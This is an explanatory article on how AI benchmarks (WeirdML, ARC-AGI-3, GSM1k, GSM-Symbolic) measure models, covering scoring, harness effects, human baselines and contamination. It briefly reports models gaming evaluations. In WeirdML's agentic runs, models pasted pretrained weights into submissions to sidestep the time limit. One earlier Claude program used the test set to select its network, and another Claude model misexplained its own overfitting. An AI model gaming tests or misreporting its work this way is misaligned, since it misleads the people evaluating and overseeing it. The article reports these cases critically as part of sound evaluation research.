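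The obvious approach, feeding all 1,024 coordinates into a fully connected network, did no better than guessing in *How good are LLMs at doing ML on an unknown dataset?* (2024), an experiment Ihle ran by hand before building the benchmark. Such a network links every input to every unit of the first layer. The one Ihle supplied as a baseline has about 657,000 adjustable parameters, more than enough to memorise 1,000 examples without learning what a star looks like. It also treats each position in the list of points as a different kind of input, although the order of the points is meaningless.

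A good solution has to give the same answer when the points $p_1,\dots,p_{512}$ change order, and when someone rotates, resizes or moves the whole picture:

$$f(p_{\pi(1)},\dots,p_{\pi(512)})=f(p_1,\dots,p_{512}),\qquad f(cRp_1+v,\dots,cRp_{512}+v)=f(p_1,\dots,p_{512})$$

Here $\pi$ is any reordering of the list, $R$ a rotation, $c$ a change of size and $v$ a shift, as long as the shape stays inside the square.

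One way to remove the order is to lay a fine grid over the square and mark every cell that contains a point. This turns the list into an image that a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in its input, can process. The program can train the network to handle different angles, sizes and positions through data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering the existing ones. A rotated star is still a star, so each labelled example can yield as many new ones as the program has time to use.

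OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, found this solution in a single conversation that Ihle recounts in *o1-preview is pretty good at doing ML on an unknown dataset*:

| Submission | Approach | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network that extracts features from each point separately | Poor |
| 2 | Points drawn on a grid and read by a convolutional network | 56% |
| 3 | A larger convolutional network, with random rotations, shifts and changes of size | Crashed |
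| 4 | The same, with the bug fixed | 77% |
| 5 | A network already trained on photographs, with most of its layers frozen | 41% |

The network in the second submission fitted its training examples perfectly but got only 56% of the new ones right, a sign of overfitting. Augmentation probably accounts for most of the rise to 77%, although o1-preview also switched to a network about ten times larger. When Ihle ran the fourth program for 250 passes through the training data instead of 50, it reached 91%. The fifth submission failed with a method that works well on many image problems. Ihle guesses that scattered points are too unlike the photographs the network had been trained on.

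The benchmark has tighter limits than that conversation, in which programs had up to an hour to run. Its first version allowed ten minutes on the 12 GB GPU, and o1-preview averaged only 32.0% on Shapes (Hard) over five runs, according to the archived page *WeirdML Benchmark*. The drop may be due partly to the tighter limits and partly to luck in the original conversation. The time limit is now two minutes, but the best score has still risen to almost 90%.

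In Shapes (Easy), the shape always has the same position, angle and size, so a network can learn which parts of the square belong to which shape. On this task, o1-preview averaged 98.0%. A model can still go wrong by treating the order of the points as meaningful. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4o wrote a network that looked for patterns among neighbouring points in the list, although the points are listed in random order. The network reached 78%. When Ihle added one line that sorted the points from left to right, the same network reached about 90%.

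Augmentation that helps in the hard task can sharply lower scores on the easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added random rotations to Shapes (Easy) and, worse, rotated each point by a different angle. Its network scored 84.5% on validation data, which is held back from training to check the network, but 22.2% on the test. Claude's explanation was that the network had memorised its training data. Ihle points out that this can't be right, because such a network would have failed on the validation data too. Claude had applied the same rotations to the training and validation data, which created a distribution shift between them and the test data.

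### Six published tasks and the undisclosed ones

Ihle has described six tasks in full. The table gives the best average any model achieved on each one in the first version of the benchmark, which covered models up to the end of 2024.

| Task | What the program has to do | Guessing | Best early average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes (Easy) | Name a shape that is always in the same place | 20% | 98.0% |
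| Shapes (Hard) | Name a shape at a random position, angle and size | 20% | 32.0% |
| Image Patch Shuffling (Easy) | Put nine pieces of a small grey picture of clothing in order | 11% | 56.0% |
| Image Patch Shuffling (Hard) | Do the same with pieces cut from a random part of a colour photograph | 11% | 11.8% |
| Chess Game Outcome Prediction | Predict who won from the list of moves | 50% | 59.0% |
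| Unsupervised Digit Recognition | Recognise digits from 26 labelled examples and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones | About 10% | 80.3% |

The two shuffling tasks differ in much the same way as the two shape tasks. In the easy version, the garment sits in the middle of a black background, so a piece showing a left sleeve probably belongs on the left. In the hard version, a piece can come from anywhere in the photograph, and the program has to work out which edges fit together. No early model did better than chance on the hard version.

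The chess games come from beginners, and always guessing that White won is right about half the time. Ihle deletes the last move from a random half of the games because a program could otherwise learn to predict the winner from who moved last. He once suspected that a good set of hand-made features would reach 90% accuracy. He now thinks 80% is very hard to beat, though he still believes a better approach exists.

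The digit task is the most conventional of the six. Early models mostly failed at it because they couldn't get a full training pipeline to run without errors. The best models now do well on it consistently, and Shapes (Easy) is essentially solved.

In 2025, Ihle expanded the benchmark from six tasks to nineteen, the total given in his post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. He kept everything about the thirteen new tasks secret except their names. The current results page averages over seventeen tasks but still mentions "thirteen new tasks" in its description, and Ihle doesn't explain the change there. He has presumably dropped two tasks from the average without updating the description. Scores from before and after the change may therefore differ slightly even for the same model.

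The new tasks are semi-private, like the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard tasks, because Ihle has to send the prompts to an outside service to test a closed model.

### Scores of the leading closed models

In *Agentic WeirdML*, Ihle reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.4%. Each score is for the model's best-scoring reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much text a model may generate while working out an answer. Both models are older than the GPT-6 series that leads on ARC-AGI-2, so these scores may understate what closed models can do by late 2026. They are still far above the 55% to 60% that the best models scored in mid-2025, judging from an older cost analysis on the *WeirdML* page. Open-weight models have made the same gains months later.

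The main results chart gives every model a 95% confidence interval, which Ihle calculates by repeatedly resampling the model's runs and recomputing the average. *Agentic WeirdML* gives no intervals for the two scores, but an experiment on that page allows a rough estimate. Ihle ran each model through all seventeen tasks twice under different conditions, and the two passes differed by 5.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.7 points for GPT-5.5. If ordinary runs vary about as much, the margin of error is around 2.4 points either way with five runs per task and 3.8 points with two. The 8.5-point gap between the models would be too large to be chance in either case. However, this estimate relies on only two pairs of runs, and ordinary runs may vary more.

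That experiment also changed the harness, the software around a model during a test. In the regular benchmark, a model writes its first program without seeing the data. In the agentic version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked inside coding tools, where they could examine the training data, run trial programs on a GPU and submit when ready. They still had five submissions, and the hidden labels were the same.

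| Model | Regular score | Agentic score | Regular cost per task | Agentic cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% | $2.60 | $5.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% | $1.80 | $9.00 |

The gap between the two models almost disappears when they are free to experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 could evidently solve the problems about as well as GPT-5.5, but was worse at writing a good program when it had little chance to test it. Both models gained by coming close to the best known result on nearly every task, and they set few new records on individual tasks.

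Averaging the best score by any model on each of the seventeen tasks gives 92.3%. Ihle uses this as an upper bound, though a new idea could raise it. GPT-5.5's regular score is already within eight points of it, so WeirdML may soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

The agentic runs also exposed a loophole. In the runs where the models submitted a file, Claude Opus 4.7 on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four trained a network beforehand, pasted its parameters into the program as a long string of text, and used the 120 seconds only to make predictions. When a model does this, the time limit no longer tests whether it can design a program that learns quickly. Ihle let the results stand because the rules allowed the method and it had barely raised the scores, although GPT-5.5 used it to set a record on one of the undisclosed tasks.

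### Few runs, repeated tries and one maintainer

Ihle gave most models fifteen runs per task in the first version and now gives at least five, or two for some of the most expensive models. His confidence intervals reflect the variation between runs, but not how much the ranking would change with a different set of odd tasks, which matters more for drawing conclusions about unfamiliar problems in general. Each of the seventeen tasks counts for 5.9% of the score, so a model that discovers the trick to one task and goes from 20% to 90% on it gains 4.1 points overall.

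WeirdML uses test accuracy as feedback, and its practice of counting the best of five submissions inflates scores slightly. Choosing a model by its test results is a textbook error, and in 2024 Ihle disqualified a program by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that scored 95% on Shapes (Easy) because it had used the test set to pick its best network. The benchmark now does something similar by design. With 1,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The best of five equally good submissions would therefore score about 1.5 points too high on average, and less than that in practice because all five are tested on the same examples.

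A larger effect is that the rule favors erratic models. A model that submits four failures and one program with 75% accuracy scores higher than a model that gets 70% every time. Extra tries alone can raise a score, so Ihle checked how much the feedback contributes. For three early models with more than fifty runs per task, he compared the best of five submissions in a normal run with the best of five independent first attempts. The normal runs did only slightly better, so most of the benefit came from having more tries. Google's reasoning model gained the most from feedback, and Ihle expected the difference to grow as models improved. The comparison covers only early models, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

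WeirdML depends on one person, Ihle, for its tasks, data and results. One advantage is that every model goes through the same software and no score comes from a developer's press release. An audit of seventeen benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* (2026) ranks WeirdML among the cleanest on these grounds. But Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that audit for the people who run WeirdML, and they only lightly edited it. Epoch AI republishes Ihle's results without running the tests itself, so its listing doesn't independently confirm them. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on the undisclosed tasks, and the choice of tasks reflects Ihle's own idea of what is weird.

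### The missing human baseline

Nobody has measured how well people do on WeirdML, so a score of 60% could mean that a model is far behind a competent researcher or far ahead of one. On ARC-AGI-2, the human study at least established that ordinary people can solve each puzzle.

Readers asked about the lack of a human baseline when Ihle announced the benchmark in *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*. He replied that a baseline would be very valuable, but that a person would need several hours per task and he had almost no funding. One commenter guessed that a task would take under an hour with an AI coding assistant and asked why Ihle didn't try an existing one himself. Ihle answered that the comparison would be unfair because he had already read many of the models' solutions and knew what worked. He also thought people should work without language models, because otherwise they could give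 the problem to the best model and improve on its answer.

Ihle later tried a substitute, described in *WeirdML time horizons* (2026). He asked four language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% on each task. He used these estimates to calculate each tested model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months.

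The 38-hour estimate is very uncertain. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Ihle also estimated three tasks himself before looking at the models' answers, and his estimates were three to eight times lower, which would reduce 38 hours to between 5 and 13. He advises against reading much into the absolute values. The growth rate is more reliable, since adjusting all the estimates to match his own gives a doubling time of 5.7 months.

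### How unfamiliar the tasks are

Much of WeirdML's raw material is well known. The clothing pictures come from Fashion-MNIST and the colour photographs from a subset of ImageNet, both standard machine-learning datasets, and the chess games use ordinary notation. PyTorch and convolutional networks must appear throughout any leading model's training data. Even a model's clever ideas can come from existing work. In 2024, Claude and Gemini proposed almost the same network for the shape data, one that processes each point separately and then combines the results, and Ihle concluded that both had probably seen the design somewhere.

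He claims only modest novelty for the digit task. He says a fairly standard recipe works on it, but the models haven't seen the dataset before, and getting the recipe to work is not trivial. The claim is stronger for Shapes (Hard), where both the fully connected network and the network trained on photographs do badly, so a model has to reason about the data instead of relying on the usual methods. WeirdML is unfamiliar mainly because the model has to work out which known method suits a strange dataset.

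Advice on solving some of the six published tasks is also now public. Ihle's 2024 posts explain how to solve Shapes (Hard) with a grid and augmentation. The archived first version of the benchmark gives what he considered the main insight for the hard shuffling task, which is that the training data include the correct position of every piece, so a program can reassemble the photographs, alter them, and cut them up again to make new puzzles. Later models may have been trained on this advice, so their gains on the published tasks are weaker evidence of original problem-solving than their gains on the undisclosed ones.

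Secrecy protects the undisclosed tasks from that kind of leak, but developers can still train models on similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges this limitation for private benchmarks in general, among which it includes WeirdML. Developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and such tasks also make convenient benchmarks, so a developer can prepare a model for a hidden test without meaning to. WeirdML's tasks are about as easy to check as tasks can be, because the model's program has to predict labels for a test set.

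## ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules must be discovered by playing

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a collection of 135 small video games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, how each game works and what counts as winning. In ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, by contrast, the model knows from the start what it has to produce.

### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, press an undo key or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. People see a coloured picture, while a language model receives the grid as text. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the original prompt began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise only explained how to submit a move.

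One of the public games, cd82, involves a container of paint. From the description in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a person might solve it like this:

1. Try the keys one at a time and compare the grid before and after. One key rotates the container, and another makes it pour paint.
2. Look for a goal. There is a pattern in the top left corner, which might be a target to copy.
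3. Combine the two. If the direction of the container affects the result, the way to copy the target is to turn the container first and then pour.
4. Try it. If the level ends, the idea was probably right, and the next level is the place to use it again.

Eleven people played cd82 in ARC Prize's human study, and eight of them completed all six levels. Everyone who got past the second level finished the game, so the main difficulty seems to be working out the rules.

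Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from elsewhere would help little. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran up to a million random moves on each game to make sure that nobody could get past the introductory level by luck.

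ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). They are easier than the other games for both people and machines. ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games.

### Scoring by the number of moves

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many moves it needs compared with people. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves that act on the game count. If people need $h_l$ moves for level $l$ and the model needs $a_l$, the score for a completed level is

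$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and an uncompleted level scores zero. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count for more, and a model can't make up for missing levels by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives 115% as the maximum.

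Suppose a game has six levels, and people need 10, 20 and 30 moves for the first three. A model completes those levels in 10, 40 and 60 moves and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, so its game score is

$$\frac{1\times1+2\times0.25+3\times0.25}{1+2+3+4+5+6}=\frac{2.25}{21}\approx 10.7\%$$

The model completed half the levels and never needed more than twice as many moves as people, but it scores only about 11%.

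ARC Prize chose this steep penalty to discourage brute force, which had worked in a preview competition in 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of moves only to break ties. A program could make as many as 96,000 moves in one game. The two leading entries both searched widely for a winning combination of moves. ARC Prize now stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as a human typically takes on a level.

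### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize recruited members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Sessions and pay were similar to those in the ARC-AGI-2 study, but each person had one attempt at each game and received the same prompt as the models. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

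As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure rests on a rule that a game qualified if at least two of about ten people completed it. In the published records for the 25 public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35.

The efficiency standard for each level also comes only from players who completed it. ARC Prize uses their median number of moves, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number completed it. Only two people completed the last level of sp80, so the one who used more moves set the standard for a level worth 29% of the game's score.

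A forum commenter, momom2, objected that this procedure makes the human score 100% by definition, however many people fail. The records support the objection. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses them to estimate that the average participant would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low figure, since it was defending its own model's result, but 48% is consistent with a completion rate of 42%. A model that scores 100% therefore does far better than the average participant.

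### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Closed models began close to zero and reached the maximum before the end of the year.

| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
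| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not labelled |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not labelled |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not labelled |

The first row comes from a revision in April. At launch, The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best human player on each level. It switched to the median player after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could make the original standard impossible to meet.

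On either version, the models had learned almost nothing about the games. A model that matched people on the first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would score 4.8%. If it did this in only about one game in ten and failed completely in the rest, it would score 0.5%.

One possible reason is that models have trouble reading a picture made of 4,096 numbers. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by rebuilding the logic of five public games with short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 moves per level, compared with 47 for people. This is only rough evidence that perception matters, because the test covered just five games and the format suits language models better than people.

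*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, that perception was not the limiting factor. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of the game tr87 in the official set-up and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. But the harness let the model run Python code to extract information from earlier grids, which could help with perception as well as memory. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

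ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, so its score of 30.16% may not have been its best. Claude Opus 5 was about two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-2 but scored almost four times as high on the games. Within a week, OpenAI argued that much of its model's low score on the games came from the harness.

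### The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter

At each move, a language model has only the information about earlier moves that the harness sends it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves most harness design choices open, including how to manage memory and whether to provide tools.

OpenAI identified two ways ARC Prize's harness limited what GPT-5.6 Sol could remember. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the move and any short note that came with it. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 grids, while one level of the game vc33 takes about 50 moves.

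OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same set-up for every company's models to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, even the two companies' July scores were not fully comparable.

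ARC Prize had originally ruled out special harnesses for official scores because people can build their own understanding of the games into them. OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about games, so this objection doesn't apply to them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what is worth writing down.
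- The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each full run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
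|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects scores with the Provider Adapter, but it changes them by up to 45 points with the Standard harness. Astra also did better with the Standard harness when it used no reasoning than when it used low effort, perhaps because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

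The Standard score of 62.7% measures how well Astra learns a game when it has to manage its own memory through notes. This is the score to compare with those of earlier models or other companies' models in the same harness. The Provider Adapter score of 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to how people use the model. It is arguably also closer to the human test, since participants could remember their reasoning from earlier moves. But if two companies' models use different memory features, a gap between their scores can come from either the models or the features.

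With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96.0% of levels. But the cost of the 99.9% run works out at about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was also large with better memory. With OpenAI's own settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. The harness can't account for most of that difference.

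The November scores are harder to interpret because *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that results use either harness, but ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model without naming the harness. GPT-6's listed 99.95% must be a Provider Adapter result, because Astra never scored above 62.7% on the Standard harness. The 100% for GPT-6.2 is probably a Provider Adapter result too. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon likely are as well, since otherwise both models would have beaten Astra's Standard score by at least 35 points about ten weeks later.

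The leading models have saturated the benchmark whichever harness they used, with scores too close to the maximum to separate them. Every open-weight model on ARC Prize's list still scored below 6%. The foundation doesn't regard the top scores as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, a doubt that also applies to ARC-AGI-2.

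### What ARC Prize found in 160 replays

The games record every move, and often the reasoning the model wrote before making it. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize used these records to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored just 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 just 0.18%.

Its staff collected 160 replays and reasoning traces from the public games and wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code compare each model's reasoning with the strategy and identify where it went wrong. They looked for patterns across games, then across the two models, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common kinds of failure.

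The most common failure was to identify what a key does without working out what it is for. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pouring paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and then pour to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as the bat-and-ball game Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.

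In other cases, a model completed a level without understanding it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Claude kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

The ka59 replay is the most useful for judging brittleness because it suggests that Claude's success on the first level depended on a false rule, which stopped working when the game changed on the second. From the score alone, Claude's failure there could simply mean that the second level was much harder. Human results also suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain the failure. Of the seven participants who completed the first level of ka59, five completed at least five levels. The other two completed only the first,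 so people sometimes fail at the same point.

Traces can also show differences between models with equally poor scores. Claude tended to settle quickly on a theory and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes named the right one, but didn't commit to it. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

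The analysis covered only two models, and both were soon out of date. The replays came from the public games, while the scores came from the semi-private ones. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" that prompted it to explain itself more fully, which may have changed how it played. Sorting the failures into three kinds also required judgement, and AI tools from the same two companies whose models were being tested did the first sorting.

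The harness may have caused some of the behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on every move because it didn't have access to its earlier reasoning. GPT-5.5's habit of reopening settled questions looks like the same problem. ARC Prize interpreted it as a weakness in forming a theory, but a model that had formed a good theory and then lost access to the reasoning behind it would behave the same way.

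Even when a trace is read accurately, the reasons a model states may not match the computation that produced its moves. Claude's talk of teleporting in ka59 is convincing mainly because its later clicks fit the same theory.

Notes that a model has to rely on later are stronger evidence. In the game wa30, Astra recorded its turn number and coordinates, and noted that it was carrying nothing and facing west. With the Standard harness, a mistake in such a note can mislead the model on its next move, so the notes are part of how it plays. The Provider Adapter also passes along private reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so the highest-scoring runs are the hardest to examine.

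## Experiments that alter a familiar test

A game replay can suggest that a model relied on a false rule, but it can't show how much that rule affected the score. Researchers can estimate the effect by taking a test that models already do well on, changing whatever a model could have memorised while keeping the difficulty the same, and measuring how far the score falls.

### The logic of a matched comparison

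For a model $f$, the drop is

$$\Delta(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{altered}}(f)$$

A model that solves the problems by a general method should score about the same on the original and altered versions. If it partly remembers the original problems, it should score lower on the altered ones, where that memory doesn't help.

To judge a score on a new benchmark, a tester has to estimate the expected score from other models' results, as in effective robustness. In a matched comparison, the expected score on the altered test is the model's score on the original. Researchers also use matched comparisons to detect leaked answers, which distort comparisons between different benchmarks.

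This method depends on the original and altered tests being equally hard, because any difficulty that the alteration adds looks like brittleness in the model. A small drop in score also doesn't prove that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, since training to the test can raise scores on both versions.

### GSM1k: new problems of the same difficulty

GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became a standard test of reasoning. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to find out how much of the models' success came from memory. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took a specified number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem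 without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Finally, the researchers removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

Two tests with people compared the new problems with the old ones from GSM8K. Given four old problems and one new one, participants picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder and may have been slightly easier. A third check used models too old to have seen GSM8K, but it provides little evidence because the largest GPT-2 model solved under 1% of either set.

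Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models, with these results among them:

| Model | Access | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | Open-weight | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Open-weight | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | Open-weight | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | Closed | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Open-weight | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
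| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi series and most from the French company Mistral did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about as well as before. Differences in model strength explain this pattern at least as well as the divide between open-weight and closed models. The larger Llama 3 model's score fell much less than the smaller one's, and Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. The researchers doubt that Mistral had protected only its biggest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

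Memorization was only part of the cause of the drops in score. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on other data that used GSM8K's style of solution. Even the most affected models could still solve arithmetic problems they hadn't seen before. Phi-2's score fell by about six points, but it still solved half of the new problems.

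### Checking a drop against sampling noise

A model's score would vary somewhat with a different selection of equally hard problems. The usual check compares the drop with its standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. For Phi-3 Medium, with 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test and 1,205 in GSM1k, the pooled accuracy is

$$p=\frac{0.869\times1319+0.825\times1205}{1319+1205}\approx0.848$$

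and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.848\times0.152\times\left(\tfrac{1}{1319}+\tfrac{1}{1205}\right)}\approx0.0143$$

The drop of 4.4 points is about 3.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about once in 500 comparisons. With only 100 problems in each set, the standard error would be 5.1 points, and chance could easily explain the same drop.

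By this test, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k at the conventional 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. Fifteen of the 17 were open-weight, and the other two were Mistral Medium and Cohere's Command. The p-values in the study's table are one-sided, although its text describes them as two-tailed, so some borderline drops look more statistically significant there than they are.

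### GSM-Symbolic: new names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates in which a program could replace the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 tests of 100 problems. In a second experiment, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

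| Model | Access | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Open-weight | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Open-weight | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-weight | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Open-weight | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | Closed | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
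| o1-preview | Closed | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the closed models' scores by between zero and about three points. Most of the open-weight models' scores fell further, though Llama 3 8B's did not fall at all. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The open-weight models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of openness from that of size.

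Many of these drops are hard to distinguish from noise. One way to judge them is to compare each drop with how much the model's score varied across the 50 altered tests. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was 3.0 points, and the original score was 2.6 standard deviations above the average, which is unlikely to be luck. For o1-preview, the original score was 1.8 standard deviations above the average, which isn't convincing on its own. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models. But all 25 answered the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have scored higher on them.

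The significance test in GSM-Symbolic treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 problems. Critics led by Desi Ivanova objected, and the researchers concede that the drops in score are not significant under the critics' assumptions. They answer that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so variation between versions is itself a sign of fragility. This is a fair argument that the models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that they had memorised GSM8K.

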